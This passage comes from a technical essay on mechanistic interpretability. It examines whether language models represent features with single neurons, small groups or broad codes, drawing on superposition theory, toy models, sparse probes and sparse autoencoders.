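Those figures are averages over random combinations of features. A network that must read its features correctly for every combination needs a wider layer. If ten overlaps of 0.044 all have the same sign, they add up to 0.44. With a features active, the sum is roughly a/√n, and keeping it below one half requires n to exceed 4a². *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, similarly reports that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the few features that best explain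 the activations, can succeed with a width proportional to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor. A researcher can run such a search, but a neuron in the next layer can't, because it only takes a weighted sum and applies its nonlinearity.

### What toy models learn

These calculations assume a code, whereas Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to find their own. The input x is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze them into m numbers, with m less than n, and then reconstruct them:

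h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the loss Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers assign to feature i. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the network.

Elhage and colleagues found that without the ReLU, the network represents only the m most important features. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are often active, but as they become sparser it starts to represent more than m of them. The first arrangement to appear is a pair of features pointing in exactly opposite directions.

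Such a pair needs only one dimension, because the network can store h = x₁ − x₂ and read the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, the network correctly reads 0.8 and 0. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, h is 0.3 and both readings are wrong. The sparser the features are, the less often both are active at once. Shi and colleagues note that as sparsity increases, the share of variance that a ReLU decoder fails to explain shrinks towards zero, while any linear decoder leaves at least half the variance unexplained.

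To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the features, including i. If a feature is at right angles to all others, only its own term remains and D is 1. For an opposite pair, the sum has two equal terms, so D is 1/2. For five vectors of length 1 arranged as a regular pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so D is 2/5. In each regular arrangement, D is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features.

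| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | D of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |

Elhage and colleagues found all four arrangements in their trained networks. The features often split into groups of this kind, each at right angles to the others, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its group.

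These are groups of dimensions, so they are not evidence for small groups of neurons. The hidden numbers h have no nonlinearity of their own, so their axes are as arbitrary as those of word embeddings, and rotating W changes neither the output nor the loss. A pentagon occupies two dimensions, but its plane can be tilted so that it involves every coordinate of h. In a toy model with 512 hidden numbers, a randomly tilted opposite pair would occupy a single dimension but have a participation ratio of about 171.

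In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the hidden layer too. This gives the layer a privileged basis, so they could treat its hidden units as neurons and examine the weights of each one. Two features can no longer share a hidden unit by using its positive and negative values, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. When features were often active, neurons tended to represent one feature each, and as the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic. The same happened in networks trained to output the absolute value of each input, which ordinarily takes two neurons per input because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

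We can't learn much from these networks about how many neurons a feature uses, because a layer with a few dozen neurons can't spread a feature over hundreds. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

### Computing more features than there are neurons

An MLP layer has to compute new features, such as "this is Arabic and it is inside a quotation", as well as store and return existing ones. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that takes yes-or-no features and computes, for every pair, whether both are present. The simple solution uses one neuron per pair, which would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 input features.

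Their layer needs far fewer. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs. It counts how many of them are present, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it activates when at least two are present. A later layer computes whether inputs A and B are both present by averaging the neurons connected to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each has a 5% chance of being connected to any given input. Each input then connects to about 500 neurons, and each pair of inputs shares about 25. If only A and B are present, all 25 of their shared neurons have an activation of 1, so the average is 1. If A is present with an unrelated input C instead, only the neurons that are also connected to C activate, which is about one of the 25, and the average is about 0.05. A network that used only one of those neurons to detect "A and B" would occasionally be completely wrong in this case, while one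 that averaged over all 25 would make only a small error.

The errors grow with the number of active features. If A is present with ten unrelated inputs, the average over the 25 neurons rises to about 0.5, and a later layer can no longer reliably detect whether B is present. This layer therefore works only when few inputs are active at once.

In this example, each input affects 500 neurons and each output is read from 25, so the layer's code is broad for inputs and much narrower for outputs. In the general construction, with m inputs and d neurons, each input feeds about √d × log²m neurons, and each pair of inputs shares about log⁴m. These formulas describe how the counts grow in very large networks and can't be used to estimate them in realistic ones. For a million inputs, log⁴m is more than 36,000, which exceeds the width of most MLP layers.

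Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights represents all these pairs before any training. To read a pair, one adds the activations of the neurons whose weights from its two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the activations of the rest. Each pair is therefore spread across every neuron in the layer, and a probe could detect it even though nothing in the network uses it.

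Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, give a construction that uses much smaller groups of neurons for each feature. Each feature gets a random set of neurons whose average size is proportional to log m, and the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. To compute "A and B", the network gives this output its own set of neurons and routes both inputs into it. Each neuron in the set receives 1 for every input present and subtracts 1, so after the ReLU it is active only if both are present. Other outputs whose sets overlap with this one activate a few of the same neurons. The next step averages over the whole set, which dilutes these stray activations, and a threshold then removes them.

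This arrangement works when each input contributes to only a few outputs, which Adler and Shavit consider the usual case in practice. An input that contributes to many outputs instead gets its own reusable code, as in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. The number of neurons a network should use for a feature may therefore depend on how many later computations use that feature. A general feature such as "this is Arabic" could reasonably occupy more neurons than a specialised one.

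### How many features can a layer compute?

A layer can store many more features than it can compute. It can store features along nearly perpendicular directions, and the number of these grows exponentially with the number of neurons. But Adler and Shavit proved that, for a broad class of tasks, a layer with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, however the features are arranged.

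The proof counts the possible tasks. One task is to output m features in a particular new order. There are m! possible orders, and each requires different weights, so specifying one takes log₂(m!) bits. A layer that connects 512 neurons to 512 others has 262,144 weights. At one bit per weight, these can specify an order for at most about 20,400 features, and at eight bits, about 134,000. Both numbers are far smaller than the 22 million possible triples of neurons, so the number of small groups doesn't limit such a layer.

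The known constructions come reasonably close to this limit. Adler and Shavit's construction needs about √m × log m neurons for m outputs, compared with a lower bound of √(m log m). For networks with many layers, Hänni and colleagues' construction needs a width of about m^(2/3). It also adds an error-correction layer after each computation layer, which doubles the depth.

Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from simple logical operations to arbitrary small networks, fitting many of them into one large network. They copy each neuron of a small network onto roughly log M of the M neurons in a layer of the large network, and recover its value by averaging the copies. If a neuron has ten copies and another active network disturbs two of them, the average is off by only a fifth of the disturbance to a single copy. As in the other constructions, the number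 of small networks that fit depends on the number of weights.

*Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects their calculation of how errors accumulate over several layers. Linda Linsefors, who found the mistake, and Bushnaq copy each neuron of a small network onto S neurons, chosen so that any two circuits share at most one. Two circuits then overlap by 1/S with a probability proportional to S², so the mean square overlap again doesn't depend on S. More copies don't change the typical error, but they make the worst errors smaller.

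They also explain why a circuit should use only a small share of the neurons. An active circuit spills a little of its activity into inactive circuits that share its neurons. The weights of those inactive circuits are still present in the next layer, so the spilled activity can pass through them and return to the active circuits as noise. A circuit lets in noise along with its signal, so one that used the whole layer would let in noise from every other circuit, while one that uses few neurons lets in much less.

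Suppose a layer of 10,000 neurons holds 50,000 circuits, each two neurons wide, and ten of them are active at a time. If nothing suppressed the noise, it would grow by a factor of about √(50,000 × 2 / 10,000), or 3.2, per layer, and would be more than 300 times as large after five layers. In the corrected construction, the typical error on an active circuit is about √(10 × 50,000 × 2² / 10,000²), or 0.14, when it first appears, and grows only slowly with depth.

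Linsefors and Bushnaq expect other ways of computing in superposition to need small groups too, although they haven't ruled out some entirely different way of removing noise. In early experiments by Linsefors, toy networks with a single layer of computation learned to connect each circuit to just a few neurons only after she added noise to the inputs, to imitate what a later layer would receive. She calls this weak evidence for small groups, partly because the loss function she used probably doesn't encourage the right kind of superposition.

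"A small share" of a layer can still be hundreds of neurons. In a layer of 12,288 neurons, 2% is 246, the kind of number a broad code uses. The argument is a reason to doubt that a feature uses most of the layer, but it is less useful for deciding between three neurons and two hundred.

A construction also doesn't show that training would find it. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examines a trained toy model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. The model did better than expected because its inputs were unintentionally mixed, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. However, Adler and Shavit report that their method, which gives each output its own set of neurons, was found in small networks trained in the ordinary way in later work by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit.

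### Does superposition belong in the MLP neurons at all?

Linsefors, who has worked on these constructions, doubts that real language models use them in their MLP layers. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), she argues that a typical transformer uses superposition in the residual stream but not among its MLP neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need superposition anywhere.

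Linsefors gives four reasons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. Correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. One method of decomposing a model's weights yielded fewer working components in the MLP layers than there are MLP neurons.

The noise in these constructions is a smaller obstacle in wider layers. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the corrected construction with hand-written weights. According to a comment below it, the construction works when T(d/D)² is less than 0.004, where T is the number of circuits, d the width of each circuit and D the width of the layer. In a layer of 512 neurons, that allows 262 two-neuron circuits, barely more than the 256 that would fit without sharing neurons. In a layer of 12,288 neurons, it allows about 151,000, compared with 6,144 without sharing. If the condition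 still holds at that width, and no more circuits are active at once than in the test, interference alone would not prevent superposition in the MLP layers of large models.

Her point about the residual stream is stronger. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each, and they all write to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, which makes 48 neurons per dimension. The attention layers and word embeddings write to it too. Superposition also does the least harm in the residual stream, because the stream only has to carry features from one layer to another, and storing features takes far less capacity than computing them.

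Measurements of real models fit this picture. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on the output layers of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each token had its own vector, and the overlap between vectors shrank in proportion to 1/width, as the mean square overlap does for random directions. These vectors belong to the residual stream, so the result shows superposition there but does not establish whether it occurs in the MLP neurons.

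Anthropic's researchers accept superposition in the residual stream but don't draw Linsefors's conclusion about neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even with a perfect list of features, some of the apparent connections between features would be useless or harmful by-products, because the features still communicate through the narrow residual stream. They also describe the neurons as polysemantic.

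Constructions differ in how much of the network they use for error correction. Hänni and colleagues use half of the layers, which would be a lot for a real model. Linsefors and Bushnaq get much of the correction from the flat part of the ReLU, in the same layer that does the computing, although their circuits must then tolerate some noise when inactive. They note that this doesn't require most neurons to be inactive, because two active neurons can produce a flat region together. For instance, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) stays at 1 for every x above 1.

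There is also some evidence that language models correct errors. A network that computes in superposition should suppress small disturbances in most directions but preserve those along its features, which may be signals. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this by disturbing the residual stream of language models, and found that they tolerate small disturbances better in some directions than in others. This makes it harder to argue that correction is never worth the resources it uses. But a model would benefit from removing noise even if only its residual stream were in superposition, so the finding doesn't establish superposition among the neurons.

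Only the last of Linsefors's reasons rests on a count from a trained language model. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* presents adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a method that splits a model's weights into simple subcomponents. It searches for subcomponents that each perform a small part of the model's computation, with only a small fraction of them mattering for any given input. If an MLP layer carried out many more separate computations than it has neurons, one would expect VPD to find more subcomponents than neurons. Linsefors reports that the number of "alive" subcomponents, those the decomposition uses, is smaller than the number of neurons.

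This is evidence against heavy superposition in those layers if the method finds nearly all the computations. The count will be too low if the method combines several computations into one piece or misses the rarely used ones, which are the ones superposition should favour. A model might also store more facts than it has neurons without using a separate piece for each, which Linsefors treats as a distinct problem. Like any count of features, the count of pieces doesn't show how many neurons each one uses.

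## How few neurons are enough to detect a feature?

In theory, a feature could use either a small group of neurons or a broad code, so answering the question requires testing real models. One approach is to find the fewest neurons needed to detect a feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tried this on more than 100 features with k-sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to k neurons.

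Their seven models belong to Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text at different sizes. The smallest has 70 million parameters and 12,288 MLP neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. Pythia's neurons are not gated and use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that never falls below about −0.17.

The features included nine natural languages, nine programming languages, parts of speech, verb tenses, capital letters, the parts of a mathematical formula, and facts about people, such as whether someone is a politician or is still alive. Each feature became a yes-or-no question about a token or passage.

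### How to fit a k-sparse probe

To fit a probe for French, a researcher runs the model on French and non-French texts and records every neuron's activation. The researcher then picks k neurons, trains a classifier on those alone, and tests it on new texts. The classifier is usually logistic regression, which gives each neuron a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the text is French.

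Picking the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, which form about 92 billion sets of three. The simplest shortcut is to compare each neuron's average activation with and without the feature, and keep the k neurons with the largest differences. This can select neurons that lead to the same errors, when a neuron with a smaller difference would help more by offsetting those errors.

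Gurnee and colleagues therefore also used an algorithm that searches for the best set of k neurons as a whole. It is slow, so they limited it to the 50 most promising neurons and one minute per search. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, retrained it on the rest, and repeated this until one neuron was left.

They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that it finds):

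F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 on new data, averaged over models and features, in the layer where each feature was easiest to detect.

| How they chose the neurons | 1 neuron | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in average activation | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 |
| Search for the best set | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 |
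| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 |

A probe using one well-chosen neuron scores only about 0.06 or 0.07 lower than a probe using eight. The simple shortcut scores nearly as well as the search. But eight random neurons score 0.755, whereas a probe that always answered yes would score only 0.33 if a fifth of the examples were positive. Traces of these features are therefore easy to find throughout a layer, and a good score doesn't prove that the chosen neurons have a special connection with the feature.

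### "Social security" and other compound words

A transformer usually receives "social security" as two tokens, which together mean something that neither means alone. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such compound words, including "blood pressure", "prime factors" and "living room". For each one they collected 2,000 short snippets ending with the phrase, 4,000 ending with the first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending with the second word preceded by a different word. The probe read only the activations on the last token, and it could not identify the phrase from just one of its words because each word also appeared in snippets without the other.

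For every compound word, they found many single neurons that separated the phrase from these near misses almost perfectly, so by this test one neuron is enough to detect a compound word.

The same neurons looked very different on ordinary text. In the smallest model, neuron 111 of layer 1 responded to "prime factors", but also to "International Coven" (the start of "International Covenant") and many other unrelated fragments. Its strongest activations were again a poor guide to the rest. When the researchers searched 10 billion tokens for them, 16 of the top 20 were in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

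So when neuron 111 is active, a later layer can't determine from that neuron alone whether the text has just mentioned prime factors. Several neurons together can make this kind of distinction if the other things they respond to differ. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with three neurons from the same layer that all respond to "social security" and mostly ignore phrases containing only one of the two words. Each also responds to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than to "social security". But the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

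A rough calculation shows why each extra neuron helps so much. Suppose "social security" accounts for one token in 100,000, and each neuron also responds to 2% of all other tokens, independently of the others. A single neuron gives about 2,000 false alarms for every occurrence of the phrase. Requiring two neurons to be active reduces this to 40, and requiring three reduces it to fewer than one. Real neurons aren't independent, and one very strong activation can raise the sum even when the other two neurons are inactive, so the actual gain may be smaller.

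Compound words suit this code unusually well because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token. "Prime factors" and "blood pressure" can never be active on the same token, so they can share neurons without their interference adding up. In the triples of the previous section, false alarms became common once a hundred other features were active. A phrase is also either present or absent, so a real occurrence is easier to tell from faint interference than it would be for a feature that comes in degrees.

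The three neurons are the clearest known example of a small-group code in a language model, but three may not be the full number. In Pythia 1B, one to five neurons usually detected a given compound word notably better than the rest, but all of the best 50 detected it well. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model may use many more neurons than a probe needs. A probe only has to separate the phrase from other text, whereas a later layer benefits from a wide gap between the two. This resembles the feature in the first section, which has a core of 3 neurons and a tail of 300.

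They tried to estimate the larger number from the probe's logistic loss, which keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in right answers. As they added neurons, the loss fell steadily up to a certain k and then stopped improving. They suggest that the k where this happens may be a rough approximation of the true number of neurons that encode the feature.

A control experiment makes it unlikely that these features point in arbitrary directions. The researchers used a random matrix to mix a layer's activations, then compared the 50 best mixtures with the 50 best neurons. Individual neurons detected compound words better, so the features line up with the neuron axes to some extent.

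Gurnee and colleagues added up the three activations themselves and did not identify a later neuron that does so, which is the same gap as in the evidence for the car circuit in InceptionV1. The evidence here is still stronger, because each neuron responds to the pair of words and not to either word alone. It is hard to see why three neurons would do this if the model did not use the phrase.

### Neurons that detect a context on their own

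A single neuron is enough to detect some features. Gurnee and colleagues probed for the language of a passage, the programming language of a file, and the source of a text, such as patents or medical abstracts. For many of these features, they found a neuron, usually in the middle layers, that was active almost only in the right context. One neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

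These probes used each neuron's activation averaged over the whole passage. A neuron that responds only to French nouns could pass such a test for French, so the paper also examines activations token by token. The French neuron was active throughout French text, but also on French names in other languages. Many of the code neurons were inactive inside comments. "French" and "code" are therefore close but inexact descriptions of what these neurons detect.

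Ablation supported this interpretation. When the researchers set the French neuron of the smallest model to zero, the model's loss on French text rose by 8% on average, while other languages were nearly unaffected. In the largest model, ablating one French neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons. One neuron can be enough to detect French in both models, but in the larger one, other neurons evidently do most of the work of predicting it. (How many neurons a model needs for a whole computation is the subject of a later section.)

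French has its own neuron while "social security" shares neurons with other features, partly because French matters on every token of a French text, so any interference would be harmful. French is also active alongside many other features, and the evidence for it accumulates gradually over many words. In a retrospective on the forum version of *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Nanda, who supervised the study, highlights this contrast as clarifying how superposition works and says that the results have largely held up.

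However, nobody has proved that a context neuron has only one meaning. Gurnee and colleagues stress that a search through random text could easily miss a rare second meaning. Their natural-language passages also all came from the proceedings of the European Parliament, so a neuron could partly be detecting the style or topics those passages share.

### Early layers, late layers and larger models

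The compound-word neurons are in the early layers, and the context neurons are mostly in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues argue that early layers turn raw tokens into a much larger vocabulary of meaningful phrases. These phrases far outnumber the neurons, so we would expect phrases to share neurons in these layers.

They looked for further signs of this in the weights, using a simple model of superposition. Suppose n features, only one of which is ever present, have directions spaced evenly around a circle, each a vector of length α. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product with that feature's direction, adds a bias b, and applies a ReLU. The reading is exactly 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for all the others if

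α² × (1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² × cos(2π/n)

Packing in more features requires larger weights and more negative biases, because neighbouring directions are closer together. With 5 features, α is about 1.2 and b is about −0.45. With 100 features, α has to be about 22.5 and b about −506.

When the researchers multiplied the length of each neuron's input vector by its bias, the early layers of all seven models stood out in this way. They concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

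The weights are weaker evidence of superposition among neurons than the three "social security" neurons are. The circle gives each feature its own neuron to read it, so it models superposition in the residual stream, where the features are stored. Linsefors, who doubts that MLP neurons use superposition, would expect that arrangement too. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that other causes could produce the same pattern, and call the weights suggestive.

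Larger models did not simply use fewer neurons per feature. On average, a small probe did better as models grew, but the trend depended on the kind of feature:

- Programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with a few neurons. Some of these features had a good single neuron only in the larger models.
- Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed from the smallest model to the largest.
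- Some of the simplest properties of the text, such as whether a token contains a digit or a capital letter, needed fewer neurons in the smallest models.

Detecting a feature may take more neurons in a larger model because the model has split it into more specific features, as Cammarata's larger image models split cars into kinds. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of text in capital letters. A large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online. A probe for "all capitals" would then need several neurons, even though each has a clear meaning and the model hasn't begun to spread the feature thinly.

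### Newer models and learned features

Pythia's neurons differ from the gated neurons of most current models, so the results may not carry over to those models. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated the experiment on the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They counted each neuron's two poles separately and compared the poles with transcoder features. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a large dictionary of units, only a few of which are active at a time.

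Shabalin and Piotrowski took their 113 yes-or-no tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The tasks range from classifying the sentiment of a sentence to predicting whether a headline made the front page. Both studies score probes by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the average AUC over the 113 tasks for four of the models they tested.

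| Model | Neurons, k = 1 | Transcoder, k = 1 | Neurons, k = 4 | Transcoder, k = 4 | Neurons, k = 16 | Transcoder, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.897 | 0.854 | 0.913 | 0.882 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.899 | 0.888 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.902 | 0.877 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.888 | 0.925 | 0.911 |

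As in Pythia, the best neuron accounts for most of the performance, and the next fifteen add only about 0.04. Neurons also score higher than transcoder features at every k, although transcoders are designed to separate features that share neurons. On Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron scored higher than the best transcoder feature on 70 tasks, lower on 18, and the same on 25. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test data to choose the best layer for each task. Another set of scores in the same paper is lower, but neurons still lead transcoder features on Gemma 3 4B, 0.854 to 0.832.

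Transcoders did better at recognising particular phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a much larger version of the compound-word test, with 1,500 two-word phrases and the same kinds of near miss. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.89, and eight neurons together reached 0.98 or 0.99. A single transcoder feature scored between 0.96 and 0.99.

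The improvement from one neuron to eight could come from a small-group code, or from a probe adding up neurons that each respond to a single word. Suppose one neuron responds whenever the last word is "security", and another whenever the word before it is "social". Their sum is 2 for "social security" and 1 for every near miss, so a two-neuron probe would be perfect even if no neuron responded specifically to the phrase. Single-neuron scores help separate these explanations. A neuron that responded to only one of the two words would have an AUC of 0.75, because it would rule out half of the near misses and be unable to distinguish the rest from the phrase. The best neurons in Gemma score well above that, so many of them must respond at least partly to the combination.

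The neurons also respond to other text, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked up the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. For transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, but for neurons it practically never did. Similarly, neuron 111 in Pythia detected "prime factors" but was most active on German.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found an exception in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its neurons into groups and uses only some of the groups on each token. It has about 90,000 of these grouped neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and the chosen neuron's strongest example contained the phrase 20.1% of the time. If having more neurons lets more phrases have their own, then phrases share neurons in smaller models because neurons are scarce. But the two models differ in many other ways,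 and Shabalin and Piotrowski call the evidence preliminary.

### What a probe can't show

High probe scores are less impressive if an untrained network can also achieve them. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared sparse probes on neurons, learned features, and the neurons of transformers with random weights.

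| Source of the units | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Neurons, keeping only the 10 most active on each token | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| Neurons of a network with random weights | 0.798 | 0.837 |

Training improved the neurons' accuracy by only 0.03 or 0.04. A random network has learned nothing about the meaning of its input, but its activations still depend on which words are present, and that may be enough for many of the tasks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly found that autoencoders with some of their parts frozen at random values scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones when a probe could use five features.

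A probe may also rely on neurons that merely correlate with the feature. Kantamneni and colleagues give the example of a probe that detects "living room" from eight features of a sparse autoencoder. One of these responds to mentions of living rooms, but the automatic description of another was "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". On text in a different language, the most relevant feature alone outperformed all eight by 0.024 AUC. The other seven therefore didn't help recognise the phrase in that language, and counting them would overstate how many units the "living room" feature uses.

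The choice of negative examples can change the answer even more. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of the feature "is a politician". If the negative examples are all people with other jobs, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for politics in general. If they are random words, it can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for people. They ran into this problem with a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. Titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to lower the score.

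A small probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to superposition. The feature may be a composition, like the green circle in the first section or Gurnee and colleagues' example of "living female soccer player", which a probe could detect from three neurons that each have one clear meaning. It may also be a collection of narrower features, as "athlete" was in Pythia 6.9B, where different neurons responded to different sports. This case is easier to recognise because an athlete usually activates only one of the neurons, whereas all the neurons in a small-group code should be active together.

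The sports neurons also show how a label can mislead. They responded to anything connected with their sport, not just to its players, and the ice hockey neuron was apparently a neuron for Canada. In the grammatical tests, one neuron responded to most verbs but not to passive ones. A model's categories may differ from those of the person who writes the labels, and a feature will then appear to need several neurons in a probe because the label fits it badly.

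Detecting false statements seemed to require many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that marks them, but probes using only a few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until it reached 90% with about 1,024 neurons. They think the probe was picking up scattered signs that a sentence had ended unexpectedly. They doubt that it found a broad code for falsehood, though that is possible.

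Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the neurons a probe selects, and the results are mixed. Ablating the French neurons made the model's predictions worse. But when Gurnee and colleagues ablated the neurons that best detected a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, the model answered questions about these facts almost as well as before. They suggest that an earlier layer may already have computed the fact, or that other neurons supply the same information.

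A more recent case offers some evidence that a model uses a small group of neurons together. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B the Russian word for "red" to translate, and found three active neurons in layer 22 that bear on the answer. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding tokens such as "ted" and "teddy". None is dedicated to red, but ablation showed that the first two together push the model towards the right answer. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as weak evidence of superposition. The group could also be a composition, since "red" is a colour word that sounds like "ted".

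## Why do learned dictionaries show features spread over many neurons?

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody has already thought of and labelled. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on billions of activation vectors, and it learns a dictionary of directions that recur in them. When researchers first examined the neuron weights in these directions, they found that most directions involved a great many neurons. This is the main evidence that language models spread features over many neurons.

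### From activations to neuron weights

For each token, an MLP layer with n neurons produces a vector x of n activations. A sparse autoencoder with m features processes it in two steps:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

The first step, the encoder, subtracts a learned constant b_d, which plays the part of the layer's typical activations, and computes a strength for each of the m features. The ReLU sets most of the strengths to zero. The second step, the decoder, starts from b_d and adds each active feature's direction, multiplied by its strength. The directions are the columns of W_d. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

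loss = |x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

averaged over the training data. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, penalises the total strength of the features, so it pays to use only a few at a time. Every column of W_d must have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

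Each column has one entry per neuron, so it can serve as the vector w from the first section. Suppose a layer has four neurons, b_d is (0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5), and a feature's column is (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0). When only that feature is active, at strength 1, the autoencoder reconstructs the activations as (1.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5). The feature uses two neurons, raising the first and lowering the third.

The encoder has a second list of weights for detecting the same feature. The two lists can differ because detection has to discount other features that share the same neurons. In a replication of the best-known study of this kind, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them. A feature can therefore have one neuron count in the encoder and another in the decoder, and researchers usually use the decoder count.

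### A one-layer model with 512 neurons

In that study, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons on 100 billion tokens of text. They then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on one with 4,096. They set aside 168 of those features that were never active in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million.

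Adam Jermyn rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of each unit's activations and gave up to 14 points: 3 for his confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well it fitted the strongest activations, 3 for how well it fitted the unit's effects on the next token, and 3 for how specific the unit was. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median score for a stretch of a feature's activations was 12. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

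Low ratings for neurons don't prove that features are spread over many of them. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. That limit rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

One explanation uses a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly in A but splits its probability among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to both. Finding out how far a feature is spread requires looking at its weights.

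### The Arabic feature

Bricken and colleagues examined a few features closely, including one for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those where its strength exceeds 5. When the researchers removed the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. The autoencoder's training doesn't use the model's predictions, so this result is good evidence that the model uses the feature's direction.

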